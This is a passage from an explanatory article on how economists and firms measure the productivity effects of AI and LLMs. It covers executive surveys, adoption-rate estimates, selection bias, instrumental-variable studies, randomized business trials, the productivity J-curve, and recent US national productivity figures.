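About 0.9 points of this come from the 12% who expected a large gain. If those executives meant 20%, the average would be about 3%. Small gains, by contrast, might not be counted at all. The executives of the invented firm, whose net gain is 0.4% of sales, could reasonably answer "no effect".

The questions also covered machine learning for data and images, robots and self-driving vehicles. Only 41% of companies used LLMs to generate text. The 89% therefore includes companies that don't use LLMs, or any AI at all, and is not the share of LLM projects that failed.

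Yotzov and colleagues support their data by showing that executives' forecasts of their companies' sales and employment have matched later results well. This is good evidence for their answers about sales but weaker evidence for their answers about AI, because executives eventually see whether a sales forecast was right but never see what sales would have been without AI. They may also overlook gains among their employees. Respondents used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week themselves, and in Denmark about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers had done nothing to promote them.

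The executives expected AI to cut employment at their companies by 0.7% over three years and to raise output by 0.8%. Roughly half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. In answer to a follow-up question, British companies that expected cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more departures. Saved hours may therefore reach the accounts through jobs that companies never advertise, and those savings are easy to overlook or to claim without proof.

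Baslandze and colleagues used two kinds of question to measure the same gain. They asked finance chiefs directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and calculated:

Implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

The implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%. Executives directly reported an average gain of 1.8%, according to Estrada. The reported gain was higher than the implied gain in every sector.

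| | Gain so far | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues: sales per employee | 0.29% over three years | 1.4% over the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues: implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% in 2025 | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Baslandze and colleagues: output per worker, reported directly | 1.8% in 2025 | About 3% in 2026 |

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects delay. Staff become more efficient while the company is still learning and experimenting, and revenue follows later. They note that in all four sectors they studied, the gain executives reported directly for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026, as one would expect if revenue lagged by a year. However, the 2026 figure is a forecast, and the same executives supplied both numbers in the same survey, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up.

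The executives may instead have overstated the gain in output. Graham told Estrada that they might be optimistic, and the paper lists optimism among its caveats. An executive who has watched a few good demonstrations can easily believe that staff have become more productive, but will find it harder to name customers who paid more as a result. The question about revenue may therefore have made executives think more carefully.

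Both figures could also be right. Suppose staff at a company produce 1.8% more per person and revenue per person rises by 0.6%. The other 1.2 percentage points may have gone into better service at the same price, lower prices forced by competition, or work still waiting at the next step. Some of it might reach the accounts later, and some never will. Readers can't tell from the survey whether this happened or the executives exaggerated, because its only measure of output is the executives' own estimates.

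The implied gain is also self-reported. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives what percentage change in revenue and employment was due to AI, although Estrada describes the gain as a calculation from actual revenue and employment data. An executive can look up how much revenue rose, but has to guess how much of the rise AI caused. The implied gain is too high if executives credit AI with sales that would have happened anyway, and too low if they credit the sales team with deals that AI made possible.

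The answers suggest how the gains might reach profit. Among companies that had invested in AI, those that rated developing or improving products as a very important reason reported an implied gain about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than the rest. The difference was the same for companies that invested to reach or serve customers better. Companies that invested to cut labour costs did not report clearly higher gains, though cost-cutting mattered somewhat more at large companies. If this is right, a business case based only on saved hours multiplied by wages leaves out the most profitable uses. But the same people reported both the motives and the gains, and an executive who bought AI to win customers may be more likely to credit it with new ones.

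Published accounts don't rely on executives' guesses, but they don't show what caused a change. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins at S&P 500 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI had produced no financial payoff there. The figures are also compatible with a 0.6% gain that higher costs or weaker demand cancelled out. But they are strong evidence against the idea that most large companies have already turned five saved hours per person per week into profit.

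## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Researchers can't tell from one company's accounts what it would have sold without AI, but they might be able to estimate this by comparing the accounts of thousands of firms, some that use AI and some that don't. The manager in the first section could compare two support teams in much the same way. Researchers first have to decide which firms use AI, and published estimates of the share of firms using it range from 18% to 88%.

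### Who counts as a user

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. It found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. At about the same time, 69% of the firms in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI. They also cite the consulting firm McKinsey's figure of 88% of organisations for 2025.

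The wording of the question accounts for some of the gap. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its adverts could truthfully answer no. By that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November the bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Among manufacturers the new question gave a share about 2.6 times as high as the old one, so joining the two series would create a false jump in AI use. From December 2025 to May 2026 the overall share stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

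Weighting matters at least as much. The 18% gives every firm equal weight, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth has 455, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of the firms use AI but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does, even if few of them use it themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the 18% to 32%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' survey, also weights by employment and gets 78%.

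Both of those figures use the same weighting, so the gap between 32% and 78% must have other causes. Allen suggests that businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The executives also counted technologies other than LLMs, and when the Atlanta Fed looked at LLMs alone, its figure fell to 54%. Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to companies, uses spending data instead of surveys. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, it estimates that 46.6% of businesses had adopted AI in December 2025. Spending data miss free accounts, and Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

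| What is counted | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services, September 2025 | Census Bureau | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any function, December 2025 | Census Bureau | 18% |
| The same question, weighted by employment | Census Bureau | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI at work, November 2025 | Bick and colleagues | 41% |
| Businesses paying for AI, December 2025 | Ramp | 47% |
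| US firms using LLMs, weighted by employment, November 2025 | Atlanta Fed | 54% |
| Firms in four countries using any listed technology | Yotzov and colleagues | 69% |
| US firms using any listed technology, weighted by employment, November 2025 | Atlanta Fed | 78% |
| Organisations using AI in at least one function, 2025 | McKinsey | 88% |

How a study defines an adopter also affects its estimate of what AI does for firms. If 90% of the firms labelled as adopters use AI, but so do 40% of those labelled as non-adopters, through accounts their staff opened themselves, the measured gap will be half the true effect. AI use in a trial's comparison group shrinks the measured gain in the same way. The labels also don't show how much a firm uses AI. A firm that tries a chatbot in its marketing department counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation. In the Census data, 57% of adopters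 use AI in three or fewer business functions.

Few of the data sets behind the studies below separate LLMs from older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand. In a review of the available data, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) writes that some sources capture firms that invent AI and others capture firms that use it, which can lead researchers to different conclusions.

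### What adopters would have done anyway

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms before they adopt it. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI were larger, more productive and paid higher wages than those that did not, and that firms whose productivity had grown faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. Fontanelli et al. (2025) found that firms with a larger share of computing engineers were more likely to adopt it. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, studied listed companies around the world and found that future adopters were already larger and growing faster. The average adopter had more employees than roughly 69% of non-adopters.

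In a simple comparison, these older differences would look like effects of AI, which is selection bias among firms instead of workers. The bias is harder to spot in the Census working paper, where firms that use AI more broadly also report better commercial performance. AI may have improved their performance, but firms that are doing well also have more money and time to experiment with it.

Comparing changes instead of levels, as with the two support teams, removes differences that were there all along. If adopters' sales grew by 8% a year before they adopted AI and 9% after, while other firms' sales grew by 4% throughout, the estimate falls from five points to one. But the remaining point may not come from AI, because the adopters may have moved their records to cloud software, hired data specialists or reorganised teams in the same year. If adopters always made all these changes together,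 no statistical method could separate the effects, because no firm would have AI without the rest.

Perhaps researchers shouldn't try to separate the effects of AI from those of reorganisation. If a company reorganised only because AI made it worthwhile, the benefits and costs of reorganising are both part of AI's effect. In that case, a manager who only buys licences won't get the same gain.

Adopters can also be firms in trouble that turn to AI to cut costs, and their falling sales then make the tool look harmful.

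### A 54% gain in Spain

Pastor-Merino, Martínez-Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI boost firm productivity?*, collected text from the web about 62,525 Spanish firms and used LLMs to judge which ones had adopted AI. They estimate that adopters sell 53% to 55% more than comparable firms without AI, and about 75% more if they use AI more intensively.

The researchers made the groups comparable with entropy balancing, which gives each non-adopter a weight so that the two groups have the same averages on chosen traits. If adopters are mostly large firms, for example, large non-adopters count for more. The method can't balance a trait that nobody recorded, such as good management. It may also fail to correct bias in which firms are labeled as adopters, because a successful firm with a big, well-kept website has more text in which to find signs of AI.

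AI is unlikely to have raised sales by 54%. If the comparison holds staff numbers constant, AI would have to raise sales per employee by 54%, whereas an assistant designed for one narrow job raised support workers' output by 15%. If it doesn't, much of the difference may be because adopters are bigger.

AI may well have helped the firms that adopted it, but most of the 54% gap in sales probably reflects which firms chose to adopt. Pastor-Merino and colleagues link adoption to sales growth that is 9% to 13% faster each year. At 11% a year, a 54% gap takes about four years to open. A firm that adopted an LLM when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would not have reached that gap by the end of 2025, so either the adopters had been using older kinds of AI for years or much of the gap existed before they adopted. A 54% gain from AI would also be hard to reconcile with national sales. If firms with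 a fifth of a country's sales each sold 54% more because of AI, total sales would rise by about 11%, unless most of the extra came from competitors.

### Borrowing adoption rates from America

Pastor-Merino and colleagues also used an instrument, meaning something that makes some firms more likely to use AI and affects their results in no other way. A lottery for licences is ideal. When there isn't a lottery, researchers have to find something that works like one.

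Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, used AI adoption by American firms as an instrument for adoption by similar European firms. Their data came from the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the US, excluding the financial sector, linked to the firms' accounts. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar levels of innovation and investment, management practices and access to outside finance. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as the instrument. A good year at a Belgian machine maker might lead that firm to buy AI, but it wouldn't lead machine makers in Ohio to do so.

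They estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The calculation resembles the one for employees who were offered an assistant but did not all use it. Say that European firms with keen American peers are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI than other European firms, and 0.4% more productive:

Effect of AI = 0.4% ÷ 0.10 = 4%

These inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that American peers affect these firms only through AI. If half of the 0.4% comes from something else these firms have in common, the true effect is 2%. Dividing by a small number magnifies any such error, here tenfold.

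The estimated effect of AI may partly reflect good management. Aldasoro and colleagues chose the American peers partly for their management and innovation, and well-managed, innovative firms tend to be more productive with or without AI. A well-run European firm therefore gets well-run American peers, which probably adopt more AI, so the instrument partly measures good management. Adjusting for country, sector, year and finances, as the study did, removes only some of this bias. The American sample is also small. Dividing 800 firms among four sectors and four size groups would leave an average of 50 in each combination, before matching on anything else.

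The assumption could fail in the other direction. If the American peers use AI to win customers from the European firms, the peers' adoption lowers European sales and the estimate is too low.

Even if the 4% is right, it isn't all a net gain from LLMs. The survey question covers "big data analytics and AI", so a retailer that analyses its loyalty-card records could count as an adopter. Aldasoro and colleagues also attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning adopters had more equipment and software per worker. As with Bob's excavator, total factor productivity therefore rose by less than labour productivity. The gain was concentrated in medium and large firms. Small firms also use AI less; 24% of firms with 10 to 49 employees had adopted it, compared with 45% of those with more than 250.

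Using an instrument can produce much less plausible estimates. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) used records of installed software to date AI adoption at 2,600 American companies with patents. By their main comparison, adopters filed about 14% more patents the year after adoption than they otherwise would have. When they used each company's past hiring links with universities strong in AI as an instrument, the coefficient rose from 0.13 to 6.1, which in their model means about 450 times as many patents. They present this as support for the first result, and it does have the same sign, but no real effect could be that large. Their data end in 2021, so they don't cover modern LLMs.

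Acharya and colleagues also estimate that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.9% at adopters and lowered it by 0.7% at other firms. Comparing the two groups may therefore overstate adopters' gain, because the difference includes the other firms' loss. With these estimates, the measured gain would be 9.6 percentage points instead of 8.9.

### Following firms before and after

Another approach is to pair each adopter with a firm that looked equally likely to adopt AI but did not, and compare how the two develop. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, did this with Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. They estimated the effect separately for each year after adoption to see when gains arrived and how long they lasted. On average, the gains were small, delayed and short-lived.

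Researchers found larger, quicker and more lasting gains among firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security, and among those that used software robots to automate routine steps. This makes sense, since a firm with a definite use in mind probably gets more out of a tool. But anyone who splits a sample by many uses will find some that look good by chance. The software robots also do not necessarily use an LLM.

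Rice and Guerrini identified AI adopters from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which listed companies discuss their results with investors. They used an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify sentences from 340,361 calls by whether they showed that the company was using or investing in AI. A freight company's mention of its new AI models for routing lorries counted, although those models were probably not LLMs, while a general remark such as "AI is top of mind for everyone today" did not. The LLM's labels matched human labels on 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described real use in two consecutive quarters.

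By this rule, 2,756 companies adopted AI between 2015 and 2025. Rice and Guerrini found a good match for 1,296 of them, a company in the same sector with similar size, margins and growth over the previous two years. Before adoption, employment in the two groups grew at similar rates. Afterwards the gap depended on the period:

| Growth of adopters compared with matched firms, percentage points a year | Before ChatGPT's release | After ChatGPT's release |
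|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.9 to +2.4) |
| Employment | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.6 (−0.1 to +3.3) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Rice and Guerrini read the left-hand column as the early dip of a J-curve and the right-hand column as the first sign that generative AI replaces labour and raises productivity. The numbers fit that reading, but the columns do not cover the same companies at the same stage of adoption. A company that adopted AI in early 2020 contributes its first eleven quarters to the left-hand column and its last two to the right-hand one. If gains take three years to appear with any technology, the right-hand column would look better even if ChatGPT had changed nothing.

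The employment result is the strongest of those for the period after ChatGPT's release, and it holds when American technology companies are excluded from the whole period. But a company that plans to cut staff may start talking to investors about AI to make the cuts sound forward-looking, and matching firms on past results can't detect such plans. Rice and Guerrini's caveats include this kind of hidden restructuring and the difference between talking about AI and using it. The matched firms may also have used LLMs without mentioning them, which would shrink the measured gap.

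### How many firms it takes

The gain of 1.6 points in revenue per employee just misses statistical significance, with 1,296 pairs of firms. Revenue is so variable that effects of this size disappear into it. Say that growth in revenue varies between firms with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs:

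Firms per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ effect² ≈ 3,530 ÷ effect²

The 1.96 sets the chance of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 sets the chance of missing a real one.

| True effect on revenue | Firms needed with AI, and as many without |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 4% | 220 |
| 2% | 880 |
| 1% | 3,500 |
| 0.3% | 39,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of firms a study needs to detect it. The effect in the last row is roughly the gain in sales per employee that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues for the past three years, so checking whether the executives were right would take far more firms than most researchers can get.

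Better methods reduce the number of firms a study needs. For example, if sector and past growth explain half of the variance in revenue growth, controlling for them halves the number. A study needs more firms when some of those offered a tool don't use it. If a trial's offer raises the share of firms using the tool by only 40 percentage points, a 4% effect on users becomes a 1.6% difference between the groups, and the trial needs about 1,400 firms in each group instead of 220.

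Studies that are too small also tend to overestimate effects. With 220 firms in each group, a difference has to reach about 2.8% to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1%, any significant gain the study finds will be at least about 2.8 times the true effect, and those are the results people quote. Large samples fix this problem but don't remove confounding. Spain's 62,525 firms are enough to rule out chance, but chance was never the most likely explanation for the 54%.

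A single company is in a much worse position, because its own revenue varies too much to reveal a small effect. If it adopts AI and grows five percentage points faster than the rest of its industry, the difference is well within the ordinary spread of 15 points. It could compare its sales with its own history instead, which is usually steadier. But even the hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, whose sales vary by about 3% in an ordinary year, would need around 70 such years to detect an effect of 1%.

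### Trials with sales as the outcome

Random assignment removes the differences between adopters and other firms, so a few researchers have randomly chosen which businesses get AI tools. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs in Kenya access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4, and measured their revenue and profit. They could not rule out an average effect of zero.

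Because small businesses' revenue varies so much, this result is weak evidence that the adviser was useless, but stronger evidence against a very large average gain. The tool gave advice and did none of the work, so it could raise revenue only if the owner asked a useful question, recognised a good answer and acted on it. Much of the business use of LLMs today, such as drafting documents or writing code, depends less on the owner's judgement.

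*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 startups in a training programme. Those that received the treatment earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers.

Companies in both groups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, an article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treated companies also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. One case, described in Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, was a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. The treated startups found 2.7 more uses for AI than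 the others, an increase of 44%. The 1.9 figure is therefore the effect of learning where to use AI among firms that already had it, so an established company can't expect the same result from buying licences.

The revenue gain also depends heavily on a small number of companies. Buteau reports groups of 255 and 260 startups and a trial of ten weeks. About a third of the startups had any revenue at the beginning, and the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme. If 250 startups earned $200,000 between them, five more successes of that size would double the total, and chance could easily put a few extra promising companies in one group. The other results, such as tasks completed and customers won, are more reliable because they depend less on a few companies.

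Kim and colleagues also used the workshops as an instrumental variable, and estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 uses, that gives about 1.9 times the revenue, so the two figures agree. The 26% estimate assumes that the cases affected revenue only by adding uses for AI. If founders who spent weeks studying successful companies also learned about pricing or what to build, the estimate is too high.

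Founders of the treated startups also said they wanted to raise 39.5% less outside investment, about $220,000 less each. This shows that they expected to need less money, but nobody yet knows whether they were right.

A large company can test an AI feature by randomly choosing which customers get it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven trials at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. Each trial randomly assigned shoppers or products to get a new generative AI feature, while prices stayed the same. The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the trials.

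| Feature | Shoppers or products in the trial | Change in sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | 44,614 | +16.3% | 5% to 28% |
| Better translation of search terms | 1.8 million | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| AI-written product descriptions | 4.8 million | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% |
| AI-written phone notifications | 13.7 million | +1.6% | −5% to 8% |
| AI-written titles for Google adverts | 1.2 million | −4.5% | −12% to 3% |

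Nearly 14 million shoppers were too few to measure a 1.6% effect on spending precisely. Only about one in 600 bought anything on the day of the trial, and average spending was 2.5 cents a person, with a standard deviation of $1.51. By the same formula used for firms, detecting that effect would take about 220 million people in each group. The share of shoppers who bought something varies much less than the amount they spent, and it rose by a statistically significant 3%. A company with noisy revenue can often learn more from an outcome that comes just before revenue, such as whether a customer buys. The test of the notifications was also diluted, because only about 40% of the treated group received an AI-written message.

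The size of the gain depended on what the feature replaced. Shoppers without the chatbot got an automatic message that no help was available, so the 16.3% is the gain over having no help at all. In further trials, Fang and colleagues found that the chatbot did about as well as human staff. A combination of AI and people sold 11.5% more than people alone, though this evidence is weaker. A retailer that already answers every question promptly should expect a gain closer to 11.5% if it adds the chatbot to its staff, and none if it replaces them. Replacing staff would instead reduce the wage bill, which a study of sales doesn't measure.

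Extra sales could also have come from persuading people to buy things they would regret. Fang and colleagues checked returns over the following year and customers' ratings, and neither got worse. They could not check whether shoppers bought sooner than they otherwise would have, or bought less from other shops.

The estimated gains add up to about $5 per customer a year. That total includes the four features with positive estimates, though the true effect of one could be zero, and omits the advert titles, which may have lost money. It also leaves out what the features cost to build and run. Managers had picked all seven features as promising, so the dozens the retailer has added since may bring smaller gains. Each trial tested one feature on its own, so adding up the results means assuming that a shopper helped by the chatbot gains as much from a better description of the same product as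 a shopper who wasn't.

Even with these gaps, the retailer learned more about how AI affected its sales than it could have from its annual revenue, because it compared millions of customers within the same weeks. A law firm with 200 clients can't do that, and would learn more by using a lottery to decide which of its staff get AI.

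## Gains that arrive late and what national statistics can show

A law firm that assigns LLM licences by lottery learns how the tool affects its staff during the months of the trial. Many economists expect larger gains years later, once firms have reorganised their work around LLMs, and they usually cite computers as the precedent.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet American productivity growth had dropped from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% after 1973 (Fortune, 2026). Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Growth in output per hour rose to roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s and then slowed, according to Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

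Computers are therefore a precedent for a long delay followed by a gain that lasts only about a decade. They are a poor guide to when the gains from another technology will arrive. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed (2026), said in a speech that electricity took nearly 100 years to raise productivity, counting from Michael Faraday's work in the 1830s. Arguments from history also suffer from selection bias, because people remember the technologies that eventually succeeded and forget the ones that firms bought and abandoned.

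### The productivity J-curve

One explanation for the delay is that national accounts leave out much of the work of adopting a new technology, such as cleaning up data, training staff and redesigning procedures. Firms don't sell the results of this work, so the accounts record the hours but no output from them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses a model to show that official figures first understate productivity growth, then overstate it when the preparation raises output.

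Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours in every period, and each hour with customers produces one unit of output. In period 2 they spend 20 hours preparing to use AI. In period 3 they spend all 100 hours with customers, and the new methods raise output to 110 units. The methods last four periods, so period 3 uses up a quarter of the 20 hours spent preparing, or 5 hours. As with Bob's excavator, an accurate measure of productivity has to count those 5 hours as an input.

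Measured productivity = recorded output ÷ hours worked

True productivity = (recorded output + new methods at cost) ÷ (hours worked + methods used up)

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with customers | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Hours spent preparing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Recorded output | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| True productivity | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | (80 + 20) ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 110 ÷ 105 = 1.05 |

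Between periods 2 and 3, measured productivity rises by 38% and true productivity by 5%. If the firm instead kept spending 20 hours a period on preparation, its recorded output in period 3 would be 88, so it would still look worse than before it started.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the unrecorded work behind computer hardware and software would make US total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. Together, the estimates imply that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The correction depends on the value the model assigns to work that nobody sold, so it is much less certain than the official figure. In the 2018 paper, they also looked for an effect of AI and found a small but growing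 one, years before firms had LLMs.

### Evidence from American factories

The most detailed evidence on whether AI produces a J-curve comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021, linked to records of tens of thousands of businesses, and scored how much each one used AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controls for many other differences. Among younger plants, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Firms that used more AI also increased their workforce by 0.8% over four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5%.

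The dip in the table appeared only in the invented firm's accounts, and the firm was as productive in period 2 as before. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the factories also suffered real disruption. Plants that used AI piled up half-finished goods, invested in robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half of the loss came from dropping management practices that had worked, and waiting alone does not reverse that part of the loss.

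The researchers also used an instrument based on whether a shortage of AI skills had kept a plant from adopting AI. This gave a loss of about 44%, which they apply only to plants whose decision depended on those skills. Even for those plants, it is hard to believe many could lose that much and stay in business. The loss may also look smaller across the whole company, because the same method gave 40% higher labour productivity at sister plants that did not use AI.

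The evidence for the later rise is weaker than the evidence for the dip. It covers only businesses that survived, so the average leaves out adopters that failed. McElheran and colleagues did not know what year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not observe when, or whether, the gains made up for the losses.

The study is also mostly about older AI, such as cameras that check finished products for defects. A factory may have to rearrange its production line to use them, while an office worker can start using a chat assistant in an afternoon.

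Evidence for a J-curve with LLMs is mixed. The listed companies that Rice and Guerrini studied fell behind similar firms before ChatGPT and may have pulled ahead afterwards, but the two periods covered different companies. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives' perceived gains also exceed measured ones. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees firms on both sides of the curve. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he says that most firms barely use AI, some have become less productive because they hired many people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked that out and gained a lot.

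Other studies found early gains instead of the initial dip of a J-curve. The support workers whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied improved in their first month with an AI assistant. Developers on open-source projects that adopted Cursor wrote far more code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. A tool that fits into existing work may cause no dip at all. An agent that takes over a whole process is more likely to cause one, but nobody has yet followed enough firms through that change to confirm this.

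### A delay needs a date and a size

Now suppose that the invented firm wasted its 20 hours. The data were useless, the staff forgot their training, and output in period 3 went back to 100. Its accounts for periods 1 and 2 would be identical to those of the firm that succeeded, so a manager who says in period 2 that gains are coming could be at either firm. If no gains appear in period 3, the manager can say that the firm is still in the dip.

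A claim that gains will arrive late can be tested once it includes a date and a size, for example that by June the teams with the assistant will close 10% more tickets an hour than the teams still waiting for it. Economic commentators often give a condition instead. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the productivity data won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Any future data could fit that prediction, because low growth could be explained by saying that companies have not started building yet.

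National forecasts of the gains from AI vary widely. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and 1% to output by 2036, according to the Canadian bank BMO. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. Tamkin and McCrory's original estimate for Anthropic was an extra 1.8 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that even with the same formula, Daron Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, reached very different conclusions in 2024 because they used different inputs.

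A small effect can be real and still never show up in national data. Say that productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, for reasons unrelated to AI. To distinguish an effect from that variation, an economist comparing the years before AI with the years after would need about:

Years on each side = 2 × (1.96 × 1.2 ÷ effect)²

| Extra growth a year from AI | Years needed before, and as many after |
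|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,100 |
| 0.5 points | 44 |
| 1 point | 11 |
| 1.8 points | 4 |

The 1.2 is an assumption, but any plausible value leads to the same conclusion about the top row. Even if the CBO is right, nobody will ever be able to confirm it from national statistics. If Anthropic's first estimate is right, a few years of the full effect should be enough to show that growth has risen, though not that AI caused the rise.

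### The latest national figures

American labour productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter, and 0.3% for manufacturing. An annualised rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so productivity rose about 0.9% in those three months.

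Many things besides LLMs affect these figures, and there is no version of the US economy without LLMs to compare them with. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.2% because output grew by 2.5% and hours by only 0.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). The economists quoted in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attribute the recent strength to high spending, weak hiring and slow growth in hours, and none of them mentions AI.

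Revisions can be larger than the effect economists are looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then cut it to 1.8%. *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a reprint of the later release in the trade publication Used Car News, gives the lower figure. In March 2026, BLS also lowered its counts of hours worked for six consecutive quarters (BLS, 2026). That raised average growth for the whole business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, a change twice as large as the CBO's forecast for AI.

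Building data centres affects national productivity figures before anyone uses the computers inside them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes a sharp rise in this investment. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units in 100 hours, and building data centres adds 3 units for 2 hours of work. Output per hour rises by about 1%, although nobody else works any differently. If the building work added only 1 unit in its 2 hours, output per hour would fall by about 1%. In both cases the change comes from making AI, and the figures would combine it with any gain from using AI.

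Statisticians also have to decide how much of a price increase reflects a better product. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, and that added AI features may be part of the reason. Suppose a company sells 100 subscriptions at $20, then adds an AI assistant and sells the same number at $25. Measured real output rises by 25% if statisticians treat the extra $5 as payment for a better product, but stays the same if they treat it as inflation. In the second case, the national figures miss the gain if the product really is better.

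### Who sees AI in the data

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the gains had begun to arrive. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, and said the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). He added that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend. The Decoder points out that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though that does not make his calculation wrong.

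The calculation has two other weaknesses. First, BLS later put 2025 productivity growth at 2.1% for the annual average and 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which is 0.7 to 1.1 points above the ten-year average instead of 1.3. Second, with the variation assumed above, growth would differ from the average by a point or more in about two years out of five, even if the trend didn't change.

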